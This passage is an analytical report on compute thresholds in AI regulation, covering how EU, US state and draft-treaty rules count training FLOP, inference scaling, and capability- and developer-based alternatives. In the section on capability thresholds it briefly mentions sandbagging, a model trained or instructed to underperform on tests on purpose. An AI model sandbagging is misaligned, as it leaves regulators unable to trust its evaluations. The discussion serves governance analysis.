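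American rules have used a threshold ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It did not specify which stages of training counted. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It does not mention synthetic data or specify whether the compute used to generate reinforcement learning rollouts counts.

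New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute. It also covered models distilled from them, if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

Scher and colleagues set much lower limits in their draft treaty because they want to stop the development of more capable models. Their ban starts slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already passed the ban's threshold.

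| Rule | FLOP | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty draft | 10²² | Approval and monitoring |
| Treaty draft, for models that already exist | 10²³ | Ban on further training |
| EU guidelines | 10²³ | Documentation and a copyright policy |
| Treaty draft | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Risk assessment, model evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports |

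A government seeking approval for a training run under the treaty would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP before the run began. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing.

### Which operations count

The European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The total includes:

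- any computation that contributes directly to changing the model's parameters
- the forward passes used to generate private synthetic data, even if the developer discards most of the results
- the training of any earlier model whose parameters the developer builds on or merges into the new one

It leaves out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and safety tests that don't improve the model
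- exploratory research and failed experiments whose results the developer discards
- training the teacher model used in distillation, or a reward model
- recalculating activations to save memory

The guidelines don't mention rollouts by name, but rollouts fit the description of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 rollouts and trains on ten, the compute for all 100 should count. The compute used to run a teacher or reward model during training probably counts too, since the exemption covers only the compute used to train that model.

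Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed a narrower rule in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They would count a computation if it updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Rollouts count because the model being trained has to generate them. The study's example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on it took about 10¹¹, so counting only the training steps would miss more than 99 percent of the compute.

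Ordinary synthetic data fails the test because a developer can store it and use it again for other models. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble favors including it. They also point out that a regulator would struggle to tell which text in a dataset is synthetic or which model wrote it. The Commission's rule better reflects where a model's abilities come from, but it gives developers an odd incentive to publish their synthetic data, because doing so could lower their compute total.

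Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pre-training compute. They reasoned that research linking compute to performance had measured pre-training, that developers fine-tune the same model many times, and that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14 percent. The last reason is now out of date because reinforcement learning has increased the compute used after pre-training. Erben and colleagues estimated that post-training took about 20 percent of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, and the share for Grok 4 was reportedly much higher.

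### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The developer then generates 5 trillion tokens of rollouts and trains on a tenth of them.

- Pre-training: 6 × 10¹¹ × 15 × 10¹² = 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Generating rollouts: 2 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹² = 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Training on rollouts: 6 × 10¹¹ × 0.5 × 10¹² = 0.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The total is 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU's threshold. If generation is not counted, the same model's total is 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the presumption of systemic risk doesn't apply.

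Synthetic data can make a bigger difference. Suppose 2 trillion of the 15 trillion pre-training tokens came from a larger model with 400 billion active parameters, and the developer generated 4 trillion tokens with that model and kept the better half. Generating all 4 trillion took 2 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹² = 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| What the rule counts | Total FLOP | Over 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
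| All training steps, but no generation | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Training steps and rollouts | 1.03 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Training steps, rollouts and private synthetic data | 1.35 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

Agent rollouts could add even more compute, because the model also has to read files, web pages and the results of its own actions. If it read 20 trillion tokens to write the 5 trillion, and reused none of its earlier calculations, the reading would add another 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission's wording seems to include this compute, since it covers the forward passes used to generate the data, but a developer that counted only the tokens its model wrote would leave it out.

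Both the Commission and the Joint Research Centre study allow errors large enough to change the result for this model. The Commission accepts an estimate the developer believes is accurate within 30 percent, so an honest estimate for the original example, without synthetic data, could be as low as 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would excuse developers from tracking in detail any techniques that together use less than 20 percent of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. They argue that compute thresholds are meant to separate models that differ by a factor of ten. Generating the rollouts took about 10 percent of the total, so the developer could leave it out of the count.

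### One model or several

The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with a large pre-training run and to include everything the same developer does to the model afterward. A developer whose model starts below the compute threshold therefore has to keep adding up the model's training compute.

A company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so another company could use nearly 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it before the duties applied. The Commission says few modifications may currently be large enough to trigger them.

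This rule leaves a gap for models made in stages by different companies. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an unrelated one adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total, 1.05 × 10²⁵, is over the 10²⁵ threshold, but the first company stayed under it and the second added only 31 percent. Another company could then add almost one-third more. The one-third criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still hold the second company responsible if it judged the modification significant enough. California's law has a similar gap, because its duties apply only to a developer that has itself used, or plans to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

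The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts compute per training run. Its limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models applies no matter who does the training, and is about 130 times lower than the EU's allowance for modifying Llama. But read literally, the draft would let someone carry out a hundred runs just below 10²² FLOP without asking for approval, each continuing from the last, for a total of about 10²⁴ FLOP, the level of the ban. The treaty's limit on unmonitored clusters would make this take about two years. Counting all the training that a model and its predecessors had received would close the gap more directly.

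Merged models raise the same problem. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, the Commission's rule gives a total of 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, because combining models seems to add much less capability than the sum implies. They concede that a developer could use this counting method to hide compute.

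### Number formats

The EU guidelines count every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic finishes sooner but the total is the same. Equal counting fits the evidence on capability. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only slightly better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

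The treaty draft counts either the number of operations performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A run of 10²⁴ 8-bit operations counts as 10²⁴, and a run of 10²⁴ 32-bit operations would presumably count as 2 × 10²⁴. Under both rules, a developer gains nothing by switching to numbers with fewer bits.

The training compute of more radical designs may be harder to count. BitNet, an experimental design, replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that its training compute might be as low as 0.16 × N × D, compared with the usual 6 × N × D. At that rate, the pre-training run in the worked example would count as 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the threshold for the treaty's ban. However, they derived the lower figure from BitNet's energy use, which is a poor basis for a legal count because using less energy per operation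 does not reduce the number of operations.

### Two ways to estimate the total

The European Commission lets developers calculate FLOP either from the model's design, as in the worked example, or from the hardware. It wants them to report the result to two significant figures and record their assumptions.

The design method is usually accurate if the developer knows how many tokens it processed at each stage. For Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a detailed calculation that accounts for text length gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6 percent. The formula needs adjusting if the developer freezes some parameters, because each frozen parameter takes about four operations per token instead of six.

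Estimates from the hardware method depend heavily on the utilization assumed. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 GPU-hours to train on Nvidia A100s. Assuming 50 percent utilization, the Commission estimates about 10²³ FLOP, which is the threshold for a general-purpose model. At 30 percent, the same GPU-hours give 6.5 × 10²² FLOP.

Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to estimate from outside, because generation has much lower utilization than training. Suppose the developer in the worked example uses 10,000 H100s, at 40 percent utilization for training and 10 percent for generation. Pre-training takes 26.3 days, generating the rollouts takes 11.7, and training on them takes 0.9. If an outsider knew only the total of 38.9 days and assumed 40 percent utilization throughout, they would estimate 1.33 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 29 percent too high.

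The developer can avoid this error by recording each stage separately. That is difficult if a GPU runs training and inference at the same time, because ordinary utilization records don't separate the two. The developer's hardware records also exclude work done on other companies' chips, such as generating synthetic text that the developer buys from an online service.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose requiring developers to report both estimates and comparing the geometric mean with the threshold. This may do little to resolve cases near the threshold. A model with estimates of 8.0 × 10²⁴ and 1.12 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have a mean of 9.5 × 10²⁴ and would not trigger the EU's presumption, even though one estimate was above the threshold.

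### The case for using FLOP as an initial filter

An error of 30 percent matters less if passing the threshold only leads to closer examination. Heim and Koessler built their case for compute thresholds on this point. They begin with the finding that models trained with more compute predict text more accurately, and that models that predict better tend to be more capable. More capable models could do more damage if misused. People would also rely on them more, so failures would do more harm.

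A regulator needs to identify the most capable models early. Capability evaluations and risk estimates would be better guides than training compute, but they take more work, and nobody can evaluate a model before it exists. A developer can calculate training compute, in FLOP, from its training plan before training starts. Heim and Koessler would leave most decisions about precautions to the later evaluations. They would allow some precautions to apply automatically above a compute threshold, provided the regulator could remove any that proved unnecessary.

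FLOP has other advantages. The total is the same whether the developer trains on H100s or H20s. A developer can't easily evade the threshold by using less compute, because the model will usually be weaker. The threshold also doesn't affect people with small budgets, since 10²⁵ FLOP costs roughly $7 million by Erben and colleagues' estimate.

Training compute predicts a model's capabilities less reliably than its prediction error. It predicts average performance over many tasks fairly well, but it is unreliable for any single task. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45 to 68 percent after extra training that used about 2 percent of the original compute. A small amount of extra compute might therefore matter a great deal if the concern is one particular skill, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

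Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than flagging a harmless one, because a model below the threshold may go unexamined. The EU's power to designate such models is only a partial remedy, because the Commission must first learn about them.

The argument gives less support to a treaty's ban, where the FLOP count is the final test of whether a training run is allowed. Scher and colleagues say that they would rather limit capabilities directly but that nobody can confidently predict them before training. They compensate by setting the limit below the level they consider dangerous and by letting the treaty's technical body permit larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving vehicles.

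### Reliance on the developer's report

The most serious practical objection is that the figures come from the developer. The AI Act requires developers to document training compute, training time and energy use, and the Commission can request the records. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two FLOP estimates with each other and with the energy used. They treat a more than tenfold mismatch as evidence that a developer has broken the rules.

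Comparing the two methods' results would catch careless reports more easily than dishonest ones. The results can differ by a factor of two even when a developer reports honestly, so a regulator can't treat every mismatch as fraud. A developer that used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reported 9 × 10²⁴ would be understating its compute by a factor of only 3.3. It could also make its false figures agree, since it supplies the inputs to both calculations.

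The regulator can also compare a model's performance with its declared compute. A model that performs much better than others with the same declared compute might have used more than its developer reported. It might also have had better data or a better training method, so the regulator can use the comparison only to decide where to investigate.

Cloud companies' records are more independent if the developer rents its chips from a separate company. But about 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would need either voluntary cooperation or other governments' help. Erben and colleagues also recommend protecting employees who expose false figures.

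These checks may be adequate for safety duties. Large developers keep careful accounts of expensive training runs, many employees know roughly how big the runs were, and a company that lies risks a fine. A treaty would also need independent evidence, since a government that broke it could silence both employees and cloud companies.

### Splitting the work across providers

A developer could also rent from several cloud companies so that none of them saw the whole job. Splitting the work doesn't change the total that counts under the law, but it makes a false report of that total harder to detect. If three companies each hosted a third of the work in the example, each would see about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

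Splitting a training run over time is much easier than sharing a training step between distant sites, which requires special methods. The developer could train at one company for two weeks, save the model and continue at another. For a model of this size, the saved files might take up a few terabytes, which a 20-gigabit link could transfer in under an hour. The developer could also split the work by stage, running the rollouts at one company and the updates at another. The first company would see a customer running inference, and the second would see a training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

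Cloud companies could report large customers to a single regulator, which would add up each customer's compute across companies. If the reporting threshold were 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need to use at least 11 companies to hide 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator would also need to know who ultimately controlled each customer, because a developer could rent through subsidiaries. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities.

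Adding up the records gives only an upper limit on training compute. A high total would justify asking the developer for an explanation, but it wouldn't prove that any one model had passed the threshold.

### Algorithmic progress

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. A 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for language models halves about every eight months, so it falls almost threefold in a year. If it fell threefold each year, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10²³ in 2026. A developer could then stay under the EU's threshold and build a model that would have taken up to 27 times as much compute when lawmakers chose the threshold.

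The rate of progress is uncertain. Erben and colleagues note that experiments at the scale of the largest models are prohibitively expensive, and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. Heim and Koessler argue that progress is gradual enough for regulators to adjust the threshold.

But whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on the regulator's purpose. A regulator that wanted to keep covering the same capabilities would divide the threshold by about three each year. One that wanted to examine only the leading models would raise it, because the compute used to train them has been growing four- to fivefold a year. After two years, a threshold that started at 10²⁵ FLOP would have either fallen to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP or risen to between 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

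The AI Act fits the second aim better, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues therefore recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ so the regulator could focus on the top 10 to 20 models. Under their proposal, the regulator would use its power of designation to cover smaller models that are dangerous.

The EU has been slow to decide whether to change its threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) cites an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged a change, and that tens of models were likely to pass the existing threshold in the coming months. The Commission had not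 committed to an update. Mayer Brown's summary of the AI Act amendments that took effect in July lists no change to the threshold.

A treaty meant to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach has to lower its training compute limit as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the treaty's technical body do this immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. They would also restrict research on better algorithms, though such research is much harder to monitor than chips. Without those restrictions, if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP after two years. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, which needs two years to reach the original limit, would reach the new one in 81 days.

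## Alternatives: inference compute, capabilities and the size of the developer

A fixed amount of training compute yields more capability every year, partly because algorithms improve and partly because operators can use more compute to run a model after training, which a threshold on training FLOP does not count. Critics of such thresholds have suggested replacing or supplementing them with limits on inference compute, tests of a model's capabilities, or rules for developers above a certain size.

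### How inference raises performance

A model's parameters stay fixed during inference, but the operator can choose how much compute to use on a problem. One way to use more is to let the model reason for longer, writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Each step becomes part of the text it uses to work out the next. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 1,000-token answer uses about 11 times as much compute for generation as one that answers directly. Ord reproduces a 2024 OpenAI chart in which the reasoning model o1 scored higher on a hard math test when it used more compute on each answer.

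Another way is repeated sampling, in which the model makes many separate attempts. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and 500 give 99 percent. Repeated attempts only help if a person or program can recognize the right answer, and they can't help with problems the model has no chance of solving. If a model has a 2 percent chance on half the problems in a test and no chance on the rest, its average success rate per attempt is still 1 percent, but 100 attempts raise its expected score only to 43 percent, and more attempts can't raise it above 50 percent.

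Operators can also run many agents at once. Each agent is a copy of the model that works through a task in steps and uses tools such as a code interpreter. Agents can try different approaches in parallel and share what they find, so later attempts can build on earlier partial results.

### How much training compute inference can replace

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, treat extra inference as one of four ways to get a more capable model without crossing a training threshold. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute reduces the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 100. Performance usually levels off after that, except in math and coding, where using 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much inference compute reduces the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

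The estimates come from a 2023 Epoch AI study of the trade-off, and Pistillo and Villalobos illustrate them with two experiments on repeated sampling. In one, taking ten times as many samples improved results as much as using five times the training compute. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in samples would improve results as much as a 125-fold (5³) increase in training compute. In the other, on a coding benchmark, a thousandfold increase in inference compute improved results more than a hundredfold increase in training compute did. They caution that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure how much training compute inference can replace.

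One proposed rule would convert extra inference into training compute and add it to the model's total. In the example given, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP counts as a 10²⁶ FLOP model because of the extra inference its developer uses, so it exceeds the EU's threshold. The example raises inference 10,000-fold but mistakenly treats the increase as 1,000-fold.

The baseline is a bigger problem. Pistillo and Villalobos put normal inference for this model at about 10¹¹ FLOP per request, which is roughly the compute needed to generate one token. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, so training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP. Training with 10²⁴ FLOP then gives a model with 91 billion parameters, which uses 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it generates. An ordinary thousand-token answer therefore takes 1,800 times the baseline. Applied literally,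 the rule would treat every chatbot of this size as a 10²⁶ model, so regulators would need a baseline that reflects the length of a normal answer.

Later evidence supports the trade-off but not a fixed ratio. Ord writes that ten times the inference can substitute for 3 to 10 times the pre-training, and gives the example of a 10²⁴ FLOP model that performs like a 10²⁷ FLOP one when given 10,000 times the inference. Ord's range comes from the same Epoch AI study, so it isn't independent confirmation. The range is also very wide. Over four tenfold increases in inference, it runs from 81 to 10,000 times the training compute.

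The rate also depends on the problem. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small models can beat larger ones on difficult reasoning tasks if they use inference well, but that the gains vary with the task and with how the system searches for and checks answers. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyzes a simplified system that generates several answers and uses a reward model to pick one. In that system, extra inference was a better use of compute than extra training when the reward model was good and the task was easy enough. The advantage shrank as the task got harder.

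Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, found that developers who expect to sample a model many times should make it smaller and train it on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. That makes a single baseline harder to defend. At 200 tokens per parameter, 10²⁴ FLOP trains a model with 29 billion parameters, which needs about a third as much compute to generate each token as a model trained with the same compute at 20 tokens per parameter. They tested 106 models with fewer than a billion parameters on fairly simple tasks, so their forecasts for large models are extrapolations.

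### The Navier–Stokes proof as a test case

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The proof shows that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's staff gave different groups different versions of the problem, moved agents over from other problems, and passed useful ideas between groups.

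The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, out of 300 billion for all the problems OpenAI tried. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million. This fits the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI executives mentioned to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

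This was a huge amount of inference for one problem, but it was so small compared with training that a rule adding inference FLOP to training FLOP would hardly change the total. Generating a token takes a third as many operations as training on one. If the model had trained on 20 trillion tokens, the 130 billion it wrote would add about 0.2 percent to its training compute. Even if the agents also read ten times as much as they wrote, without reusing any calculations, inference would add only 2.4 percent.

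Whether a limit on inference would register it depends on the unit:

| Unit | Navier–Stokes effort | Ordinary chatbot service |
|---|---|---|
| Per query | About 48,000 output tokens per agent message | 1,000 tokens per answer |
| Per task | 130 billion tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| Per deployment | 300 billion tokens for all problems | 200 billion tokens a day, for 100 million users |

A per-query limit is the easiest to apply, but it would probably miss this case. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, and each may have involved several calls to the model, so the typical call was probably shorter than 48,000 tokens. Reasoning models can generate that many tokens when answering one hard question.

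A limit per deployment would instead catch too much. The whole Navier–Stokes effort produced fewer tokens than the chatbot service in the table produces in 16 hours, so any limit low enough to catch it would also catch popular services that answer simple questions. Capacity monitoring wouldn't distinguish the effort from those services either. About 830 H100s could have generated the 130 billion tokens in 88 hours if the model used 100 billion parameters per token and the chips ran at 10 percent utilization.

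Compute per task comes closest to measuring what matters, since the Navier–Stokes work used 130 million times as much compute as an ordinary answer. But someone has to decide where a task begins and ends. OpenAI's agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, and staff gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Including the Euler work could raise the total from 130 billion tokens toward 300 billion. OpenAI could work this out because it ran everything itself, but a cloud company whose customer split the job among many accounts would see only separate requests.

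The case doesn't show how much training the extra inference replaced. OpenAI used a new model that was already much better at mathematics, and the company did not report how a single agent would have done. The case also isn't an example of a developer evading a training threshold, because OpenAI's most capable model was probably above every existing threshold anyway.

### Rules that take inference into account

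Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, a poster at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes adding three duties to the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Developers would declare the highest reasoning budget that a user can set for one call, test for dangerous capabilities at the highest budget they deploy, and keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. The declared budget is a limit per query, so it has the weakness described above. The poster recognizes that an agent's task can involve hundreds of calls, but it also says that inference compute can then far exceed training compute. That could be true of all a model's tasks together, but it was not true of Navier–Stokes, a far larger task than most.

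Ord suggests a second, lower threshold for models trained to use a lot of inference. A rule might cover these models above 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training, and all others above 10²⁶. Regulators wouldn't need to count tokens, but they would have to decide which models have had such training, and Ord worries that this would make a clear threshold less clear.

Counting tokens is technically easy when a company provides the model as an online service. *Beyond Training* found that all four large providers it examined already record the tokens used by each request, including reasoning tokens. The survey also rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling inference and found none adequate against a state with strong technical capabilities that runs the model itself. Token records are therefore of little use for verifying a treaty. They also don't exist for people who download a model and run it on their own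 chips.

Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that many developers would use inference compute to avoid a threshold, because it makes every answer more expensive. This is a good reason to expect little evasion by companies with millions of customers, but it applies less to someone who needs to achieve a valuable or harmful goal only once. Ord makes this point about thieves who steal a model to help them acquire a chemical or biological weapon.

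### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold applies when a model scores above a set level on specified tests. These may be general benchmarks, such as sets of exam questions, or tests of a specific dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado wants the US Congress to ask the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to define "frontier model" by capabilities and update the definition regularly. One advantage is that models with the same abilities would face the same rules, whether those abilities came from a large training run, better data or imitating another model.

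The main drawback is timing. A developer can test partly trained versions of a model, but nobody can test a model before training starts. Even tests required before release can come too late. OpenAI began training its new model on August 28, set it to work on the Millennium Prize Problems on September 1 and had the proof by September 5, while the model was still in training and unreleased. To catch such a model, a rule would have to require frequent tests during training and before internal use.

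The threshold also depends on how reliable the tests are. Erben and colleagues point out that scores change with the wording of the prompts, that most benchmarks cover narrow subjects, and that a low score may mean only that the testers failed to bring out an ability the model has. A developer could also train or instruct a model to do badly on purpose (known as sandbagging), or submit a different version from the one it deploys. Combining many benchmarks into one score and standardizing the prompts would reduce some of these problems, but not the incentive to cheat.

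A test also needs a set inference budget, because a model with a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100. Caparelli Piochi's proposal to test at the highest deployed budget deals with this in principle, but testing a model on one problem on the scale of Navier–Stokes would cost millions of dollars. Testers could instead try several smaller budgets and check whether the score is still rising as the budget grows.

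Policy writer Dean Ball and law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan raise a different objection in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argue that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Governments currently get most of what they know about these risks from developers, so losing that information could be serious. The objection is much weaker if the developer already has to run the tests for another reason, such as the amount of compute it uses.

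### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote the main paper in favor of regulating companies instead of models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They suggest a law could instead use spending on compute alone, or combine the two measures.

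They compare AI developers to banks. A regulator can approve a drug as a product because the drug stays the same after it leaves the factory, but a bank's safety depends on what the bank does every day. Similarly, some risks of AI development don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal the design of a better training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or run hundreds of small models together as a system more capable than any of them.

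A company-based trigger also avoids many of the hard questions about counting FLOP, such as whether rollouts or synthetic data count as training and when an updated model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that regulators using FLOP rules may soon have to decide how to count a model that keeps learning while customers use it. Under a company-based trigger, the Navier–Stokes effort would have raised no difficulty, because OpenAI would be covered however it divided its compute between training and inference. Ord thinks the secrecy around models that companies use only internally may strengthen the case for this approach.

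One objection to a spending trigger is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labor law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer to the objection that smaller developers may also build dangerous models. Erben and colleagues estimate that a training run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million, so $1 billion would pay for more than 100 of them. A company could do several each year and stay well below the trigger.

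Spending is also hard to measure. Erben and colleagues considered a threshold on the cost of training a model and found no standard way to decide whether that cost should include salaries and failed experiments. A company's research budget clearly includes those costs, but a company like Google would still have to separate its spending on general-purpose AI from its other research.

A developer's total compute is easier to check from outside, if the rule counts the chips it can use as well as those it owns. OpenAI rents most of its computing capacity, so a rule based only on ownership would miss OpenAI and cover the companies it rents from. For a treaty, total compute seems to be the only useful company-based measure, since a government laboratory has no revenue and may keep its budget secret.

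California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and applies its strictest rules only to developers that also have at least $500 million in revenue. Maldonado reports that New York adopted California's language in March 2026 and dropped its own $100 million cost test and its coverage of distilled models. An Illinois law and a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives take the same approach.

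The revenue test can only narrow the law's reach. It spares small companies as more of them pass 10²⁶ FLOP, and Maldonado cites an Epoch AI forecast of more than 200 models above that threshold by 2030. But it does not extend the law to a rich company whose most capable system is a small model that uses a lot of inference compute. A new company could also raise billions from investors, train a frontier model and escape the strictest rules because it had little revenue.

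### The dispute over compute as a proxy for risk

The alternatives matter more if training compute is a poor guide to risk, as Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues. Cohere develops language models, so it has a commercial interest in how governments regulate them. Its primer claims that compute does not determine a model's capabilities, and that capabilities do not determine how dangerous the model is. Risk also depends on the training data, the safety work and the setting in which people use the model. Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with the weight below which doctors treat a newborn as at risk, where the link between weight and harm is well established.

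For the first claim, Cohere lists small models that outperform much larger ones. For example, its own 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 beats the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the list compares numbers of parameters, and a small model can use a lot of training compute if it trains on enough text. The list also compares newer models with older ones, so part of the difference is due to algorithmic progress.

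Reasoning models provide better evidence. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and math but almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Caparelli Piochi cites DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1's reported results after about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, well below even the EU's threshold. Both models show that a FLOP threshold can miss models close to the frontier, but they don't show what inference alone can do, because they gained from reinforcement learning as well as from longer reasoning.

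Defenders mostly accept that the proxy is imperfect. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* makes much the same practical case for it as Heim and Koessler, and adds that governments could align a compute-based rule with their rules on computing hardware. Caputo (2025) points out that training compute also gave governments advance warning, because they could see which companies were gathering chips and roughly predict what the next models could do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* maintains that a threshold is a means to an end and needs a mechanism for updating it.

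Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab and wrote the essay behind its primer, called the 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ thresholds arbitrary. Replying to her, Erben and colleagues agree that regulators should explain their reasoning openly, but argue that their own method, setting the threshold to capture the 10 to 20 most advanced models, has a scientific justification. They leave inference out of the count because the developer's customers often decide how much to use. That reasoning fits a model sold as a component better than it fits OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI ran itself.

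Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how a rule treats models below its threshold. Ord thinks compute thresholds may still be worth keeping because models with the most training also benefit from extra inference, so they are still likely to be the most capable. Extra inference is therefore a limited problem for a regulator who uses a threshold to find the leading models and test them. It is a much bigger problem for a treaty that treats every model below its limit as safe. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's researchers propose a ban, could perform like a 10²⁶ FLOP model if it used up to 1,000 times the usual inference. To keep the same capabilities out of reach, the treaty would need a training limit about 100 times lower, or inspectors would have to limit inference as well.
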